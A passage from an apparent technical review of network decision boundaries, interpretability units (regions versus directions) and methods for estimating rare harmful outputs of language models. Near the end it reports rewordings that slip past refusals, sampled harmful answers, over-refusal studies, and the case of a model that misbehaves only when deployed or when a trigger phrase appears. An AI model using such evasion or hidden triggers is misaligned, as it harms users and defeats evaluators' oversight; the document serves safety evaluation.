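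The images are also spread very unevenly across the regions. In the restricted network for coats and pullovers, one region contains 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear classifier labels 89.4% of them correctly. Even if that classifier got all 126 of the other images wrong, it would still label 88% of the full set correctly. Logistic regression, which fits a single linear classifier to all the images, reached 84.7% at best, so a better linear classifier existed than the one it produced. The network's higher accuracy therefore cannot come mainly from setting a few awkward images aside to make the rest easier to separate, which is the explanation Chu and colleagues suggest.

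OpenBox reproduces the network's predictions exactly. Chu and colleagues compared it with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered versions of one input. On 600 test images of coats and pullovers, LIME's predictions were often far from the network's. For about half of the test images, OpenBox gave the image and its nearest neighbour identical explanations, because both lay in the same region.

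But the list is exact only for the regions it includes, like the boundary that Dong and colleagues computed from training examples. An input designed to fool the network may fall in a region that contains no training image. The list is also short only because these networks are tiny. In a large image classifier, nearly every photograph probably has a region to itself, since Sotoudeh and Thakur found about 14,000 segments on a line from a black image to a photograph. OpenBox would then produce about as many entries as there are training images.

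### How much one neuron changes the map

To shorten the list further, we need a way to tell which regions are similar. Two regions that share a side usually differ in the state of one neuron. Near the border, that neuron's weighted sum is an affine function of the input, u·x + c. Let v be the change in the network's output per unit of the neuron's output. When the neuron switches on, it adds v(u·x + c) to the network's output, so the weights of the region's affine map change by v times u.

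In a network with thousands of neurons, changing the state of one neuron normally changes the affine map only slightly. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) therefore roughly measure how different two affine maps are by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns, which is the number of neurons whose states differ. They assume that no neuron has unusually large weights and expect the relationship to hold on average rather than for every pair.

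In the six-neuron network, the number of neurons that differ between two regions can be a very poor guide to how similar their outputs are. Only neuron 4 switches across the diagonal, but the output changes from −y to −x, so the two weight vectors are at right angles. The patterns 110010 and 001001 differ in five of the six neurons, but the output is −y in both regions.

One can also compare the affine maps directly. Sattelberg and colleagues treated each region's map as a point in space and grouped nearby points. For all their networks trained on handwritten digits except a ResNet, one or ten typical maps were enough to keep much of the accuracy. A single affine map is a linear classifier, so part of this result probably reflects how easy the digits are to tell apart.

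*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) simplifies the network itself by merging borders that are nearly parallel and removing some that hardly any input crosses. The paper calls these borders "decision boundaries", but they are where neurons switch on or off. In a small network with random weights, the simplified version matched the original with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. Errors on rare inputs can still be large when R² is this high.

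### Why meaning might depend on the region

Black and colleagues were interested in meaning as well as length, and wanted to know what the basic unit of an explanation of a neural network should be. Many single neurons are poor candidates because they respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit with one meaning monosemantic.

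Another candidate is a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. On this view, each direction represents a feature, which is a property the network detects, such as fur or a car wheel. The size of the activations along that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if the directions are not all at right angles, but then the features interfere with one another.

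ReLU can remove this interference if it is weak. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents several features, including A in the direction (1, 0) and B in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A later neuron detects A by subtracting 0.7 from the first neuron's activation and applying ReLU. If only B is present, with strength 1, the result before ReLU is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the later neuron stays off. If B has strength 2, the result is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, and the later neuron switches on as if A were present.

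The effect of a direction can therefore change when the activations get larger. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in one layer of InceptionV1, the network's answer changed to "cheetah". They proposed groups of neighbouring regions as the unit of meaning, since the network computes nearly the same affine map throughout such a group. They call the regions polytopes, and made three predictions:

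- A direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with one meaning.
- Region borders are denser between inputs with different meanings than between inputs with similar ones.
- When the activations are scaled up or down, the network's answer changes where borders are dense.

The regions in these experiments lie in a hidden layer's activation space, and the patterns usually cover the neurons from that layer to the output. For one late layer of InceptionV1, the activation space has 40,768 dimensions.

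### Clusters with one meaning

For the first prediction, Black and colleagues grouped activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with a clustering algorithm that finds densely packed points. Sharkey later explained that they had used six tokens (words or parts of words) from each 1,024-token text for GPT-2, and the activations at one fixed position in each image for InceptionV1.

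Most clusters had a single recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. In GPT-2, grouping the on/off patterns by Hamming distance also produced recognisable clusters. One in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for patients in medical trials. Others contained decimal points or references to figures and tables.

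On/off patterns are enough, even though they leave out how active each neuron is. Each pattern imposes an inequality for every neuron, and together these inequalities confine the activations to a small region.

The evidence for the prediction itself is weaker. Black and colleagues judged the clusters by looking at examples and did not report what share of them had a single meaning. In addition, GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth activation function, so it does not compute exactly one affine map within each region defined by an on/off pattern.

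One reader pointed out that the paper could be making two claims. The first is that a network gives similar activations to inputs with similar meanings, which is unsurprising. The second is that the activations along a single polysemantic direction fall into separate groups, each with one meaning. Clustering whole sets of activations supports the first claim, but the second would be much better evidence for regions.

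In a further test, Black and colleagues used a standard technique to extract 64 directions from the activations of one GPT-2 layer. These directions were also largely monosemantic, which suggests that some directions keep their meaning across many regions.

### Borders within and between classes

For the second prediction, Black and colleagues compared the activations that pairs of images produced in InceptionV1. For each pair, they divided the Hamming distance between the two on/off patterns by the ordinary distance between the two sets of activations. This gives the approximate number of borders per unit of distance, although it misses any neuron that switches on and off again along the way.

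Borders were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, which was not the case in an untrained network. The difference was large relative to the uncertainty in measuring it (t = −14.7), which practically rules out chance, but Black and colleagues call it small. Their chart makes it look larger because its axis starts at 80% of the average density.

The difference grew in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues had expected this, because early layers represent details such as lines and curves. Two photographs of dogs may have few lines in common, but both contain fur and a dog's face, which later layers represent.

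They also moved gradually from one image's activations to another's and estimated the density along the way. The density was highest in the middle, where the answer changed several times, but they describe this trend as relatively weak.

### Answers that change where borders are sparse

The third prediction held only in part. When Black and colleagues scaled a layer's activations down towards zero, the borders were densest about halfway. They found a shell of dense borders around the origin in every direction they tried, even starting from random noise, but not in an untrained network. When they scaled the activations up, the activations crossed fewer and fewer borders, yet the network's answer still changed many times.

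As in the six-neuron network, the answer can change even when no neuron switches. If we multiply a layer's activations by s, each class's score is a straight-line function of s until a neuron switches. For example, a "dog" score of 3s + 1 overtakes a "cat" score of 2s + 3 at s = 2.

Region borders are therefore a poor guide to decision boundaries. The network's answer can change many times where borders are sparse, and borders are almost as dense between two images of the same class as between images of different classes. In the untrained version of InceptionV1, the answer did not change as the activations grew or shrank, even though that network also has region borders. Black and colleagues think this may be a quirk of their version of the network.

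Grouping regions by their patterns makes the decision boundary even harder to find. Each group replaces many slightly different affine maps with one typical map, which loses the exact position of the boundary. Grouping could also hide a small region with an unusual answer if all the other regions in its group have the usual one.

### Regions or directions?

In an online discussion of the paper with Black and colleagues, one reader noted that every ReLU network has such regions, even one with random weights, so their existence does not show that they help explain what a network has learned. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones partly addresses this objection, because the differences between classes and the shell of borders appeared only after training. The comparisons show that training moves the borders, but not that regions are the best unit for an explanation.

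The same reader argued that people who explain networks through directions do not assume that a network is linear. A nonlinear layer can turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and the task is to work out how.

Sharkey replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. For example, if every border passes through the origin, scaling up the activations keeps them in the same region, so regions behave much like directions. He thought regions mattered for explaining what a perfectly linear model could not.

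Another objection concerned LayerNorm, which rescales the activations in GPT-2 and similar models before each layer uses them. Rescaling does no harm if a feature is a direction, but if a feature is a region, it could move the activations into a different region. The reader suggested that this would push such models towards using directions, and Sharkey agreed that this seemed reasonable.

*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, a later post, explains why making the activations larger cannot move them into another region within a single MLP layer, the part of a transformer built from ordinary neurons. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the activations and divides the result by its typical size. The subtraction turns (3, 1, 2) into (1, −1, 0) and turns (6, 2, 4), which is twice as large, into (2, −2, 0). The division then makes the two identical, so the MLP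 layer gives the same output for both. The post's result contradicts the first prediction for GPT-2.

The post calls a direction monosemantic if the layer applies a single affine map along it, but such a direction may still mean more than one thing to a person. A commenter pointed out that the argument applies only when the activations consist of that direction alone, because adding a second feature changes the overall direction and may carry the activations across a border. The post's author agreed and suggested measuring how smoothly the layer's output changes as one direction turns into another.

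*Re-Examining LayerNorm*, from Conjecture, the company where Black and Sharkey did this work, says both regions and directions are "unhelpful, or even harmful" for understanding how normalisation affects what a network represents.

The most serious objection was about combining features. One reader asked how regions could help identify what photographs of sunny days have in common and then add it to a photograph of a duck. With directions, one could just add the "sunny" direction.

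Sharkey called this "one of the major research questions" that had to be answered before regions could be really useful. Each cluster might stand for a combination of several features, and clustering could not separate those features. Ten features that can each be present or absent independently form 1,024 combinations. Clustering might need a separate cluster for each combination, whereas a description by features needs only ten entries.

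He suggested looking for directions in the space of on/off patterns, so that several could be present at once. But he expected these directions to interact, in which case adding them would not always work. In the paper, Black and colleagues say they are not sure whether the benefits of describing a network by its regions outweigh the drawbacks.

### Features and circuits

Much interpretability research has since described networks in terms of features and the circuits that connect them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a layer's activations into features. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) explains that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that only a few features are active at any one point. The sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, approximates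 the original activations.

An autoencoder's description allows several features to be present at once, which clustering does not. Unlike a full list of regions and affine maps, however, it leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. It also does not directly give the effect of a combination of features on later layers. Black and colleagues point out that predicting which later neurons will switch on usually requires calculating the interference between features. Features can therefore suggest why a network gave a particular answer, but they do not give the exact place where the answer changes.

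Supporters of features can reasonably argue that an incomplete description made of recognisable parts helps people understand a large network, since nobody has a readable complete one. But it does not help someone who needs to rule out a forbidden answer, because the part of the network that the features leave out might produce that answer.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports redundancy and hidden polysemanticity (more than one meaning per feature) in the features that sparse autoencoders find. It also shows that a transformer's activations cluster around one main direction. A feature that is off most of the time must respond to a direction nearly at right angles to the main one, and it is active only in a narrow region. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which cites the work of Black and colleagues, examines whether sparse autoencoders can represent concepts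 that form a curved surface instead of a single direction.

Some researchers split up features that have several meanings using methods similar to grouping regions. *Circuit Insights* (2025) collects inputs that activate a feature weakly as well as strongly, because an explanation based only on the strongest examples often misses some of the feature's uses. It then groups the inputs by the circuit that activated the feature. In one group, the circuits contained many features related to medicine, along with others that respond to abbreviations. Some features appeared in the circuits for most inputs and were hard to interpret.

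*MonoQPM* (2026) uses activation patterns directly to separate concepts that activate the same feature of an image classifier. For each channel in a layer, the method records the share of image positions where the channel is active. For a channel active at 12 of 49 positions, it records about 0.24. This makes images easier to compare, but many activation patterns give the same shares, so the shares don't identify a region or its affine map.

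## What boundaries mean for language models, and how rare outputs are estimated

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. We can treat it as a classifier with tens of thousands of answers, but much of what is true of a small ReLU classifier is not true of a language model. Its inputs are separate texts with nothing in between, the function it computes is not piecewise linear, and it usually samples its answer at random from the probabilities.

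### Prompts instead of points

Language models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens. In principle a table could list the model's answer to each one, but nobody could compute or store it.

The closest thing to a boundary point among prompts is a pair of prompts that differ in one token and get different answers. A 20-token prompt has 20 × 50,256, or about a million, neighbours that differ from it in one token, so checking them all takes about a million runs.

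Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. In Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the list has 3,072 numbers, so a 20-token prompt is a point in a space of 61,440 dimensions. The model can also process points between prompts, and it has decision boundaries in the usual sense in that space. But almost all of those points correspond to no text, so a boundary can run between two prompts without affecting either.

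### A linear map for one prompt at a time

Even in the embedding space, a language model with attention and smooth activation functions has no list of regions with one affine map each. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that one can still get an almost exact linear description of the model at a single prompt.

The method freezes part of each nonlinear step at the value it has for that prompt. For example, the activation function Swish multiplies x by an S-shaped function of x. At x = 2 the S-shaped function is about 0.88, so the output is about 1.76. If we freeze the 0.88, Swish becomes the linear function 0.88x, which is correct at x = 2. At x = 1 the linear function gives 0.88, while Swish gives 0.73, and at x = −2 it gives −1.76, while Swish gives −0.24. For ReLU, the linear function at x = 2 is x, which is correct for every positive number.

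Golden also froze parts of the attention and normalisation steps, which turned the whole model into one matrix per input token. These matrices reproduced the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one in a million, or one in a thousand at lower numerical precision.

The close match shows less than it seems to, because for any nonzero input and any output, there is a matrix that turns one into the other. These matrices are more informative than an arbitrary one because they come from the model's weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "Golden" and "highway".

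The matrices do not help find a boundary. Golden notes that the model is "not piecewise linear" and that the matrices become very different a short distance from the prompt. He considers this less important for language models, since users never enter the points between prompts. But a prompt with one token changed also needs its own matrices, so a complete list would have an entry for each of the 10⁹⁴ prompts.

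### Boundaries between tokens and between behaviours

If a program always picks the next token with the highest score, the model is an ordinary classifier, and the boundary between two tokens is the set of inputs where they tie for the highest score. Chat systems usually draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so crossing the boundary might only raise a token's chance from 49% to 51%.

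The program adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens involves 500 choices, each of which changes the input to the next. If each choice independently had a 0.1% chance of making the answer go wrong, about 39% of 500-token answers would go wrong.

Most practical questions concern a kind of behaviour, such as whether the model answers a request or declines it. A model can decline in many ways, so a judge, either a person or a program, has to label each output. One can then define the boundary as the place where the probability of declining passes 50%, or some other level.

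This boundary depends on the judge as well as the model. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals. Under a stricter definition of "refusal", the ranking changed, and Llama scored higher than GPT (79.7% versus 56.8%).

### Maps of in-context classification

In-context learning means that a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used it to plot decision boundaries in two dimensions. Each prompt listed up to 256 examples, each with two numbers and a label, followed by two numbers without a label. The researchers kept the examples fixed, set the last two numbers to the coordinates of each point on a 50 × 50 grid, and coloured the point by the label the model chose,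 so one map took 2,500 queries.

The researchers tested seven models, from a Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o. In the simplest task, a straight line separated the two classes. Classical methods produced a smooth boundary, but with 128 examples the language models produced ragged ones, with patches of one label inside the area of the other. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but their boundaries were not consistently smoother. More examples also raised accuracy but did not remove the patches.

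Reordering the 32 examples or renaming the labels moved the boundary. Storing one model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 8 changed its answers mainly where the two labels had been about equally likely.

The patches may arise partly because these models process numbers as text, and two numbers close in value can look quite different as text. The results of further training fit this explanation. Training a model on 1,000 other classification tasks smoothed its boundary when the training changed the embedding or attention layers, but smoothed it less when only the final layer changed.

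These maps have the same limits as other slices, since each covers only 2,500 prompts that differ in their last two numbers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have smoother boundaries.

### Where models start to decline

Prompts can't be arranged on a grid, so researchers look for the boundary between answering and refusing by rewording them. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) made small changes to prompts that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o should refuse, without changing their meaning. Both models refused more than 94% of the altered prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that was not refused. A model can therefore have a high refusal rate even when many prompts lie close to the boundary.

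Wording can also move harmless requests across the boundary into refusal. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models were asked to judge whether texts were offensive. When the prompt did not require an answer, Llama2-13B refused 74% of the time and Gemma2-9B 40%. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the wording made little or no difference.

The outcome for a single request is often more predictable than a group's average refusal rate suggests. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. One group of requests had an average refusal rate of 57%, which the paper attributes to genuine uncertainty. If so few requests were near 50%, that average probably comes mostly from mixing requests that a model usually declines with others that it usually answers.

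*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) looks for the boundary in the model's activations. Harmful and harmless prompts formed two clusters, and harmless prompts that the model was likely to refuse lay near the border between them. The method selects these prompts using the direction from one cluster to the other, which partly explains why they lie near the border.

Boundary cases can also serve as training data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy. Training on these pairs sharply reduced refusals of harmless prompts near the boundary, while refusals of harmful prompts stayed high. Because both prompts in a pair share a topic, the model must have learned to respond to more than the topic.

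### Why plain sampling fails at one in a billion

None of these studies covers more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts. The statistical alternative is to estimate the probability that an input falls on the wrong side of the boundary, without locating the boundary itself. Researchers call this low-probability estimation when the output is too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

If a model gives a forbidden output for one prompt in a billion, testing 65,536 random prompts can't give an accurate estimate of that rate. The chance of seeing the output even once is about 1 in 15,000, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero. If the output does appear once, the estimate is 1 in 65,536, which is about 15,000 times too high.

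If 65,536 tests never produce the output, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 46 in a million, whether the true rate is one in a billion or zero. To measure a rate of one in a billion to within about 10%, we would need to see the output around 100 times, which would take about 100 billion tests. But a model that receives a billion such prompts a day would produce the output about once a day.

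Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a test for methods that might do better. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They drew prompts from eight random sources, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, choosing each token independently. For each source, they picked up to 256 target tokens and asked how often each would get the highest score as the next token.

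The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton measured them with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts, then limited each estimation method to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different source, one whose prompts lead to the rare output more often. It corrects for this change by counting each prompt x that produces the output as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the prompt's original probability and q(x) is its probability under the new source.

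For example, suppose the target appears only if three positions in the prompt contain three particular tokens, each with a probability of 1/1,000. The target then has a probability of 10⁻⁹. Now raise the probability of each of these tokens to 1/2:

1. One prompt in eight contains all three tokens, so 1,000 prompts give about 125 hits.
2. Each hit counts as (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹.
3. The estimate is 125 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁹, with a typical error of about 8%.

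If we know which tokens to favour, a thousand prompts give a better estimate than a hundred billion did before. Wu and Hilton tried two ways of finding these tokens. The first estimates how much each token raises the target's score in each position, then favours the helpful tokens in each position separately. The second takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts where the target scores highly. The walk can find tokens that matter only in combination, such as two identical tokens at the end.

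If another set of three tokens in the same positions also produces the target, the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁹. The new source rarely produces that second set, so 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will still be about 10⁻⁹, with no sign that anything is missing. Importance sampling is correct on average, but only because the extremely rare runs that find the second set give huge overestimates.

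### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling has to find prompts that produce the output, which can be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen result, but we can easily estimate the result's probability by treating the output as random.

Activation extrapolation is an attempt to use this kind of reasoning. It runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations, and estimates how often activations drawn from that distribution would produce the target output.

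The simpler of Wu and Hilton's two versions measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score and fits a bell curve to the gap. The other splits each set of final activations into two parts and recombines the parts across prompts. Suppose the target appears when the two parts add up to more than 10, and three prompts give (6, 1), (2, 5) and (3, 3). None of these pairs adds up to more than 10. Combining every first part with every second part gives nine sums, and only 6 + 5 exceeds 10, so the estimate is 1/9.

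In the same way, 65,536 prompts give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect a probability of 10⁻⁹. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. If the second part is never large when the first is, then 6 and 5 never occur together, and the true probability could be zero. Recombining the parts also doesn't help if only one of them affects the target.

### Results on small transformers

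Wu and Hilton scored each method with a loss that depends on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
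| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk did better in the larger models. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations of tokens matter more there. Even so, a loss of 1.48 is what would result if every estimate were about 11 times too high, or if every estimate were nearly four times too low. More prompts helped the recombination method only up to a point, so its main weakness is that it assumes independence.

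The scores also overstate the methods' accuracy, because they depend on true probabilities that nobody would know in practice. The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test without this adjustment, using a loss that can handle zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. Recombination avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest targets.

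They added a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with ordinary activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, generates new ones that are at least as close, and repeats. If nine stages each keep a tenth of the activations, the estimate is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. This method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from target to target. It did better than recombination when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, but worse when the loss penalized underestimates much more. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

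The staged method can also reach activations that no prompt produces. The "true" probabilities are uncertain too, because at a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion prompts give only about four hits, which implies an error of about 48%.

Parulekar and Liu report that the sampling-free algorithms in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) can outperform sampling, including on rare events. But those algorithms apply to wide networks with random weights, not to trained language models.

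### Rare answers to a single prompt

Wu and Hilton's models always pick the most likely token, so only the prompt varies. When a model samples its tokens, a single prompt can also produce rare answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. They compared one answer per request, generated by always picking the most likely token, with 10,000 sampled answers.

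| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. Olmo's 17.9% suggests such mistakes were rarer than that, at least for Olmo's answers.

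Angell and colleagues also applied importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered model that gives harmful ones more often. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

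*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples from the unaltered model and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a bad answer for each prompt in a test set. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts, and the paper uses this growth to forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many prompts. The forecast has to assume that later prompts resemble those in the test set.

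### Rare under one distribution

Every estimate of this kind depends on how often each prompt occurs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a staged method to estimate how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested ten open-weight models for both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers only. They generated the prompts with a formula that turns random numbers into strings of tokens, and the estimates varied substantially when the formula used a different model's embeddings. They present their figures for comparing models, not as failure rates in actual use.

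Even a very rare output can come from a vast number of prompts. If a model gave a forbidden output for one in a trillion of the 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, 10⁸² prompts would produce it, and an attacker needs only one. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits on harmful behaviour.

Wu and Hilton hope that low-probability estimation could help even with a model that behaves well in training but badly once it detects that it is in use. They suggest using a distribution of prompts broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in use. A low enough estimate would then rule out the bad behaviour.

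Estimation is difficult because the probabilities can be extremely small. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its prompt contains a certain five-token phrase, so anyone who knows the phrase can trigger the behaviour every time. A random 20-token prompt contains that phrase with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³, more than a trillion times smaller than the rarest targets in Wu and Hilton's test.
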